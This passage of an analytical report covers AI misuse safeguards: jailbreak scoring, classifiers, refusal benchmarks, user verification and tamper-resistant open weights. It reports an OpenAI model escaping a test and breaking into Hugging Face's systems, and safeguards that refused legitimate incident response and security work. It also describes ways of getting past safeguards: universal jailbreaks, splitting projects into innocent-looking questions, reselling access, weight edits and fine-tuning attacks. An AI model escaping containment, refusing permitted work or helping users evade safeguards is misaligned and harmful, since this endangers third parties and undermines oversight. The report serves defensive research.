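The new classifier also doesn't address the reported fear of Chinese access, since a filter on dangerous requests can't identify who is making them. Officials either cared more about the jailbreak than about Chinese access, or Anthropic's other commitments reassured them. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

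### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the Amazon bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one in a draft that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score is based on four questions:

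- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

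Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on that question ends the assessment at CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly because it would have given an attacker a way into countless systems. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

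This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and it matches the definition of uplift in the case for gates. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave no capability gain, so it would rate CJS-0. The rule would also have spared Anthropic the suspension, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring. An outside tester can at least check capability gain by giving the same task to other models.

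The moving baseline creates a more serious problem. Suppose five companies each release a model that can write dangerous exploits, and attackers can jailbreak all five. Each company can say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing to what the other four provide, so every jailbreak scores zero even though attackers are much better equipped than before. The scale measures the danger each additional jailbreak adds, so a government also needs some measure of the total danger.

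The same comparison determines what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until the company can better identify trustworthy users |
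| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Applying the table exactly would require knowing whether other models could find a flaw that nobody has found yet. That can't be determined from the request, so the developer has to judge from signs such as how complex the task looks. As rival models improve, some requests should also move from the second group to the third, and the developer will have to keep retraining the classifier to reflect this.

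Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and let every user ask it to find flaws in source code, much the same activity that had led to the suspension less than three months earlier. The company reports no sign of a critical jailbreak. It also reports a wider safety margin than before and fewer false flags than at Fable 5's launch, and a more accurate classifier could achieve both. But the false-flag figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic counts a flag as false if the classifier isn't meant to block the request, and it's unclear whether that includes requests it deliberately blocks in the margin.

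### Narrowing the margin for biology

Fable 5's restrictions on biology were much broader than those on hacking. At launch, the classifiers flagged almost every biology question, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic says it accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could give a would-be weapons builder significant uplift. This was a firmer claim than developers made when they added safeguards in 2025.

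On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Staff repeated the steps for building a classifier. They rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at biology than Fable 5.

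The 85% figure is good evidence that a careful description of what to allow can remove most false flags, though it also reflects how indiscriminate the original classifier was. Anthropic gives no similar figure for safety and says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. A narrower margin probably lets through a few more disguised requests, and the number of those matters more for judging the gate than the reduction in false flags.

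The remaining restrictions are harder to lift. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules may not help much, because legitimate and harmful projects can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. For this work, Anthropic plans to check the user instead.

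### What outside testers find

A developer can change a classifier at any time without releasing a new model, so test results from launch day go out of date. The biosecurity group SecureBio tracks these changes with BioTIER, a benchmark of 542 biology prompts written by experts. One part contains risky prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users, including some that verified researchers should be able to ask. The other contains harmless prompts, some of them borderline, that a model should answer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first part and zero on the second.

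SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found several changes that happened after release:

| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October to 5 November | Steady at about 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | 97% to 99% throughout |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two earlier runs | 46% → 74% | Held steady |

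SecureBio attributes all three changes to the safeguards around the models, because they came from differences in how often a classifier blocked the request. For Gemini, the model itself made all the refusals in the first run, while classifiers made nearly all of them in the second.

The Opus 5.5 result is the most encouraging. Anthropic released the model with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, and within a week it answered many more harmless questions while refusing almost as many risky ones as before. This supports the company's claim that it can reduce false flags without simply making its safeguards more permissive. After the change, Opus 5.5 still left more than four in ten harmless prompts unanswered. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all of them, but it also answered about a fifth of the risky ones. Some of these prompts are deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals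 than the scores suggest.

BioTIER uses a fixed set of prompts, so a high refusal score doesn't show that the safeguard would withstand a jailbreak. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the best outside evidence on that question, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It replaces the slow part of an attack, in which a skilled person guesses at wording and studies each refusal.

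The institute's later tests suggest that experts still need hours or days to get past classifiers. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. With Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch, because a jailbreak can work throughout a long task and still unlock only a few kinds of harm. The extra days are useful because hacking a real network usually takes many steps.

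Breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards took six hours, about as long as the institute needed for the better-defended system in its 2025 report, so the time needed to break the strongest safeguards doesn't seem to be rising steadily. Most criminals would need far longer, but the relevant attacker for a pandemic weapon may be a state laboratory with skill comparable to the institute's and much more time. CNAS also points out that developers defend against such attacks by overcorrecting, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and that this hurts legitimate users.

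## Access for verified users

Legitimate and harmful projects can involve the same steps, so a vaccine researcher and a weapons builder, or a network defender and an intruder, may ask for help in the same words. Even a perfect message classifier couldn't tell them apart in that case. To treat them differently, a developer needs information about them that isn't in the message.

### Matching answers to credentials

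The case for checking users comes from Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. It has five steps:

1. Many requests fall in a grey zone, where the same answer is harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it and why.
2. A system that judges only content must therefore refuse some legitimate users or help some attackers, wherever the developer draws the line.
3. Refusal training and classifiers can take account of a user's circumstances, but they infer them from what the user writes, and an attacker can write anything.
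4. Verified credentials, such as a confirmed post at a research institute, are much harder to fake.
5. A developer should therefore sort answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and release each category only to users with matching credentials.

Wybitul suggests starting with two levels of access. Everyday questions would need no check, while questions about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need proof of an institutional affiliation. If the system classified an answer as restricted with high confidence, it would refuse an unverified user and explain which credential would unlock the answer. In borderline cases it would answer but keep a fuller log for later review. It would refuse clearly harmful requests even from verified users.

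The scheme still needs a classifier, but the classifier's mistakes do less damage. If it wrongly flags a virologist's request, a verified user doesn't notice, and an unverified one finds out how to get access. Wybitul also proposes using gradient routing to put virology knowledge in its own module, so that activity there would trigger the check, but hasn't tested the idea.

Step 4 is the weakest because the harm, according to step 1, depends on both who is asking and why, and a credential is good evidence only of who is asking.

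### Projects split into harmless-looking questions

An attacker can also exploit a filter that judges one message at a time by splitting a harmful project into questions that look innocent separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian user building spying tools and fake login pages to use against other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions.

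Several questions from one person can reveal a risk that no single question does. Suppose one in 100,000 people asking about a subject is building a weapon, and that such a person is twice as likely as anyone else to ask each of ten questions. A single question raises the probability to one in 50,000, which is far too low to justify blocking it. All ten multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about one in 100. That is high enough to justify a closer look, but only someone who can link the ten questions to one person can calculate it. The exchange classifiers described earlier read one whole conversation at a time, so an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the questions across conversations, accounts or companies.

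The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. An honest vaccine researcher might ask all ten, in which case the last nine add little evidence about the person's purpose beyond the first. Even a complete record of someone's questions may therefore leave their purpose unclear, and a credential can help clarify it.

Wybitul argues that access control stops unverified users from splitting up a project. This works if the pieces still fall into a restricted category, as questions about viral proteins might. It wouldn't have stopped the Iranian user, because no developer could demand credentials for web development.

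*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes combining identity checks with monitoring for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. The proposal borrows from the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A researcher's institution would vouch for them and answer for their conduct. Software would screen the molecules they design, and the company hosting the tool would compare their activity over time with their declared purpose. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generated sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would lead to a fuller investigation. Feldman and colleagues argue that monitoring is needed to detect gradual misuse, and identity checks are needed to trace it to someone.

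### Who gets access and what they must prove

The largest experiment with restricted access began with Claude Mythos Preview. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. By then, the company was reporting that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

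Since 6 October, anyone who does security work has been able to apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
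| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, specialised hacking models |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team must document its organisation's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized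 Access, the tier that Glasswing members are joining.

Some safeguards still apply to approved users. All three of Anthropic's tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, and the biology restrictions stay in place. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members ask and has people review automated warnings. For the Mythos models, it keeps the data for 30 days by default.

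The two companies have partly swapped positions on openness since the spring. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's relatively open programme with Anthropic's short list of organisations. Now every tier of Anthropic's programme includes its strongest model, Mythos 5.2, so an individual researcher with a passport can use it for defensive work. OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members and relaxes them only for Red, which individuals can't apply for.

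Access for biologists has come more slowly. In August, Anthropic was still enrolling the first participants in a scheme it was developing with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life scientists the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, and their research must fit their institutional mission. They must have channels for reporting misconduct, have a named person who watches for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

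### One model in two forms

Anthropic's current public model, Fable 5.2, and its restricted model, Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, any gap between their scores comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For hacking and protein design, Anthropic lists only the Mythos scores, presumably because Fable's classifiers would have blocked much of the work.

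This design follows from leaving the capability in the model. Selective gradient masking is meant to let a developer remove hacking ability cleanly, so that the public gets a model without it and vetted users get one with it. Without a way to do that, the developer has one capable model and can only vary the safeguards around it. This is practical, because the company trains only one model and can change someone's access without retraining it, but anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers is then using Mythos.

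Offering a restricted version to verified users also makes the public version easier to release. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such a model. Fable 5 came out about a week later with a very wide safety margin, and verification lets security professionals and biologists regain the capabilities that this margin blocks.

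### Suspected weapons research on Claude

Anthropic's September report contains the best public evidence on whether verifying users would help. It describes five research projects that could have supported biological weapons. In each case, the users got around the company's ban on customers in certain countries. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its claims.

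The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform routed its traffic through American servers, used a service that keeps no record of content, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and soon used subscriptions under new identities. Claude later edited papers from the project that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

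In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. In the third, an account created from a random email address was reselling access to more than a dozen customers. One of them had Opus 5 write a full grant application, in about an hour, on how smallpox's relatives disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifiers let most of that work through because Anthropic designed them to keep known weapons from novices. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the names of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

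The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", but Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. When the company examined a month of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Identity checks would probably have stopped the methods these users relied on. A user with only a random email address couldn't pose as a laboratory, and a reseller with a dozen anonymous customers would struggle to provide a passport and proof of employment for each. Whoever ran the chikungunya platform would have found it harder to get new identities. Knowing the institution also helped in that case, because the military connection was part of what prompted the investigation.

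The checks would have been much less useful for judging the users' purpose. Several appear to have been real scientists at real institutions, doing work they could honestly describe as medical, and a credential check would have confirmed that. An application would probably have failed because of the applicant's country or institution, but a rule that excludes whole countries also excludes their civilian researchers. Having an institution vouch for its staff fails when the institution itself is the danger. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science.

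Monitoring might catch some of what credential checks miss, such as a researcher who hides the name of a toxin. But it requires the developer to keep records, and the chikungunya platform avoided this by using a service that kept none. The platform also shows that one company can do little alone when its rivals accept the requests it refuses. Feldman and colleagues propose that companies share lists of banned users, but this works only if the companies can recognise the same user under a new name.

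Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases are strong evidence that classifiers aren't enough by themselves, but they do little to show that verification would be enough, because none of these users had gone through a verification programme and none was using Fable or Mythos.

### The cost to legitimate users

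Security teams complain most about delay. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) describes what happened in July after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused, and staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco argues that attackers don't have this problem because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made commercial models' restrictions worth tolerating.

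Anthropic replies that defenders can apply before they need help. Defense Access covers incident response, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. A two-day wait is too long for a team that applies in the middle of an attack. Red Team Access is currently missing its two-week target because of demand.

Bianco's claim that restrictions don't hinder attackers at all is too strong. The people in Anthropic's report put up with resellers, disguises and repeated bans to use Claude when unrestricted models were available, so they must have thought it was worth the trouble. However, Anthropic can't count the attackers who used other models instead. The Hugging Face case does support Bianco on one point, that refusing to analyse an intrusion protects nobody if an open-weight model can do it well enough. The argument is weaker for finding new flaws or writing difficult exploits,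 where the restricted models may still be well ahead.

Some of the delay comes from classifier errors that verification shouldn't have to fix. In November, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described a developer's attempt to secure his own product. Claude found a flaw, but then the safeguards interrupted the work. He used GLM 5.3 instead of applying for an exemption. Anthropic says ordinary secure development doesn't require verification, so under its rules he shouldn't have needed an exemption.

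He also objected to handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention. The second objection overstates the current terms, since organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. This protects trade secrets but reduces the monitoring the programme depends on. Anthropic plans to resolve the conflict by running automated checks on data that stays on the customer's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the passport images under a contract that limits their use. Anthropic doesn't keep copies but can view the images, for example to review an appeal, and users must still trust both companies not to lose them.

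The objection that verification excludes legitimate users is harder to answer. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent client work. Individuals can't get it at all. For biology, Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers and would treat an institution's refusal as a sign of risk, but this would count against people who only lack contacts. They would also judge whether an institution is trustworthy by signs such as a biosafety committee and research funding with government oversight, which a laboratory in a poor country may not have.

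Access is also worth money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and notes that selective access lets both AI companies sell their most dangerous capabilities while restricting them. A security company that gets access early may build products its competitors can't match, and the developer deciding who gets access has its own commercial interests.

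Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to give people the model's results without access to the model. A customer's security product runs Mythos in the background and returns only a list of flaws or suggested repairs, and the customer can't ask it for an exploit. This could reach many hospitals and small firms that would never qualify for the higher tiers. Some risk remains because a list of flaws in widely used open-source software would also help an attacker.

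### Stolen accounts and insiders

Verification gives criminals a reason to steal approved accounts. Anthropic's report describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that lets a program use Claude on the company's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Cyber Verification Program requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days, which would have limited the thieves to a week unless they also stole the next key. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will ban long-lived keys and require a login method that resists phishing.

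A criminal who qualifies for verified access doesn't need to steal it. One criminal in the report, who broke into companies and extorted them, also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims for reporting security flaws. Anthropic lists people who earn such rewards among those who can apply for Defense Access. If the claim is true, this person had a real professional record while committing crimes against the same companies.

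Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce the chance of approving such a person, and logs make it easier to identify them afterwards, but that may be too late for some harms. A company may be able to cut off a hacker partway through a long intrusion, but Opus 5 wrote the smallpox-related grant application in about an hour, and a reviewer who read the log the next day could not have retrieved it from the user.

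## Models whose weights are public or stolen

A company that hosts a model can ban users, retrain classifiers and review its logs, but it can't use these measures against someone who runs their own copy of the weights. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes four kinds of safeguard: safety training, real-time monitors, limits on access, and maintenance such as repairing newly found weaknesses. Publishing the weights leaves little except the safety training, because people can then run the model without an account and delete any classifier that comes with it.

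The holder can also fine-tune away the safety training. If a developer has only suppressed a dangerous capability, publishing the model releases that capability too. Whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed therefore matters most for open-weight models.

### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lies between hosting a model and publishing it. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer then sends requests to that copy, while the developer keeps the weights and leaves its gates in place.

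However, fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads, so a probe that worked on the original model may fail on a customer's copy until the developer recalibrates it. A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem, but a customer could try to train the model to answer in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise.

The developer also controls the training, which it cannot do for a downloaded model. It can limit the number of steps or reduce the influence of suspicious examples. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe a defence called Antibody that reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning. Their survey of defences for open-weight models leaves out defences applied during fine-tuning because these work only if the developer runs the training.

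### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering the pretraining data has withstood far more fine-tuning than post-training defences have, but a developer with a finished model needs something it can add at the end. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. It simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail:

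minimise λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and L_TR is high when that attacked model is good at the dangerous subject. L_retain is high when the model before the attack has lost ordinary abilities, and the two λ factors set the balance. For dangerous knowledge, the procedure is:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard, so that the model starts out bad at the dangerous subject.
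2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps.
3. Work out which changes to the copy's weights would make it worse at the subject again.
4. Make those changes to the original model, together with changes that protect its ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat 750 times with varied attacks.

In step 4, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can apply a correction computed for the copy directly to the original. This approximation avoids tracing how each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which an exact calculation would require and which takes a great deal of computing power.

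The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell quickly, because the model had learned to obstruct only the start. When they instead rewarded it for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words, it eventually learned to obstruct the simulated attack at every step.

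They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology, most of them 500 steps long.

| Defence | WMDP biology before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks, average | Other MMLU subjects before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

This was a large improvement in resistance, but scores on other subjects fell by more than 12 points. Few people would choose to download a model that had lost so much general ability. TAR was also less reliable against attacks unlike those used in its training, including some that train only a small set of added weights. A version designed to protect refusals worked much less well. After fine-tuning, it complied with about 64% of harmful requests, compared with about 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

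### How the defences fail

Later tests have mostly weakened the case for tamper resistance. Zloczower and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and others that changing the random seed, the training software or the data could overturn the original conclusions about TAR and RepNoise.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known ways of getting past a refusal without fine-tuning. One edits the weights directly, and the other writes the start of the model's answer. The paper tests both on TAR and on SEAM, a defence that trains a model so that learning from harmful data damages its general ability. The attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded, usually from below 10%, to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

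TAR resisted the edit to the weights better than SEAM. On one set of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the edit raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which inflates the success rates, although ten well-chosen versions achieved about 85% of the full rate on average. They also trained TAR to protect refusals, so their results are weak evidence about the version that suppresses dangerous knowledge. A judging model decided whether each answer was harmful but did not check whether it was correct.

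Still, the result exposes a gap in how researchers had tested these defences. The model had already learned harmful material in pretraining, so an attacker only had to remove its refusal, but researchers had assumed that the attacker must teach it the material. When Kuo and colleagues added their own attack to the training, the attack's success rate fell by 10% to 20%.

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each protects against a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes to the weights or trains for a few steps. The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train.

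They applied six of the defences, not including TAR, to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the data three times. They did this at each of three learning rates, which set how far each step changes the weights, for a total of 72 runs.

Every defended model was more harmful after further training than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to Llama 3.1. Its six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

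Any increase in harmfulness since release counted, though, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on Zephyr-7B, but that model started with an average score of 42.5% on general tests, against 66.4% without the defence. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that had lost much of its general ability. All the training examples were harmful, so the runs also can't show whether the models recovered old knowledge or learned something new. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who has the weights if either takes so little work.

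A defence that lasts 500 steps is more useful for a fine-tuning service than for public or stolen weights, because the developer can stop every customer at 500 steps.

### Blocking the attacker's gradient

A newer method tries to stop fine-tuning from working at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use the fact that a model learns through gradients, which say how much each weight should change. In many models, these signals pass through units called gates. The signal that reaches a gate's weights is:

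c · φ′(u) · h

In this equation, u is the gate's input, h is the activity from earlier in the network, c is the combined influence of the rest of the network, and φ′ is the slope of the gate's response curve. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, but its magnitude is only about 0.002 at u = −8, so the gate's weights barely change there. The method briefly trains a disposable copy on dangerous text to find the gates that respond most, then trains the original model so that those gates receive strongly negative inputs on such text.

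The gain over older methods was small. Late in a 150-step attack on Zephyr-7B, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology and 30.2% on cybersecurity. The model scored 34.8% and 31.1% with the best rival defences, and 65.4% and 43.8% with no defence.

In biology, the comparison defence was plain RMU. Łucki and colleagues had restored an RMU version of the same model to 61.6% with ten harmless examples, so an attack that leaves RMU at 34.8% is probably too weak to show which defence is stronger. In a separate test with invented authors, when the attacker's data differed from the defender's, sealing gave the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, no protection by the fifth pass through the attacker's data.

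Developers could also pretrain a model in a way that makes it harder for others to fine-tune. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained only a secret 70% of a model's weights and left the rest at their random starting values. Outsiders don't know which weights were trained, so when they fine-tune the published model they disturb both parts, and the training is less effective. On a model with about 1.1 billion weights, fine-tuned accuracy on one question-answering task fell from 79.4% to 63.8%. The protection is only partial, and it hinders vaccine researchers who want to adapt the model as much as attackers.

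### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Nobody can yet make an open-weight model reliably resist tampering, but a developer can measure how dangerous the model becomes after tampering. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

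They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

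The biology training worked, mostly because gpt-oss stopped refusing and learned to use the browser well. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In OpenAI's biology tests, it scored below the company's closed model o3 on all but one, where it was a point ahead. In SecureBio's tests, it was about equal to o3, and it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, with browsing.

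The hacking training achieved little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early, which suggests the model was limited more by its general competence as an agent than by its knowledge of hacking.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with a similar one trained on the full datasets and found no visible effect on biology scores. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict the stronger filtering experiments.

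OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they couldn't. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

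METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method but not the merits of releasing the weights. The study by Wallace and colleagues was unusually thorough, but it could have missed some of the danger. They acknowledge that further pretraining on the filtered documents might have improved the model more, and that they used fairly simple software around it. However, they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

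### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI's first question is about absolute risk, or how dangerous the model is. Its second is about marginal risk, or how much the release adds to what attackers can already get. The argument for judging a release by marginal risk is that if an equally capable model is already on the internet, withholding another one protects nobody and denies people its benefits. Hugging Face, for example, benefited from an open-weight model when it used one to investigate its break-in.

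The objection, as with Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks, is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Let D₀ be the help an attacker can initially get from the best open-weight model, and Dₙ the help available after n releases. Each release's marginal risk is the increase in help over the previous level, so the marginal risks of n releases add up to Dₙ − D₀. This total can grow without limit even if a rule caps each increase. If help becomes catastrophic at 80 points, the starting level is 50 and developers accept any increase of 4 points or less, the eighth release could reach 82 without anyone having broken the rule.

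Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level without any obvious jump. They also warn that, at the current pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level.

Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one measures how much a release adds only if attackers can already get the closed model's full ability. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what jailbreaking could achieve. Better gates on the closed model leave attackers with less of that ability, so an equally capable open-weight release gives them more.

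Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure of what one developer's decision changes, provided that other developers would not have held back too. It is a poor rule for a government or for the industry as a whole. It is also no use to the first developer who publishes something dangerous, whose decision has to be based on absolute risk.

### How far behind open-weight models are

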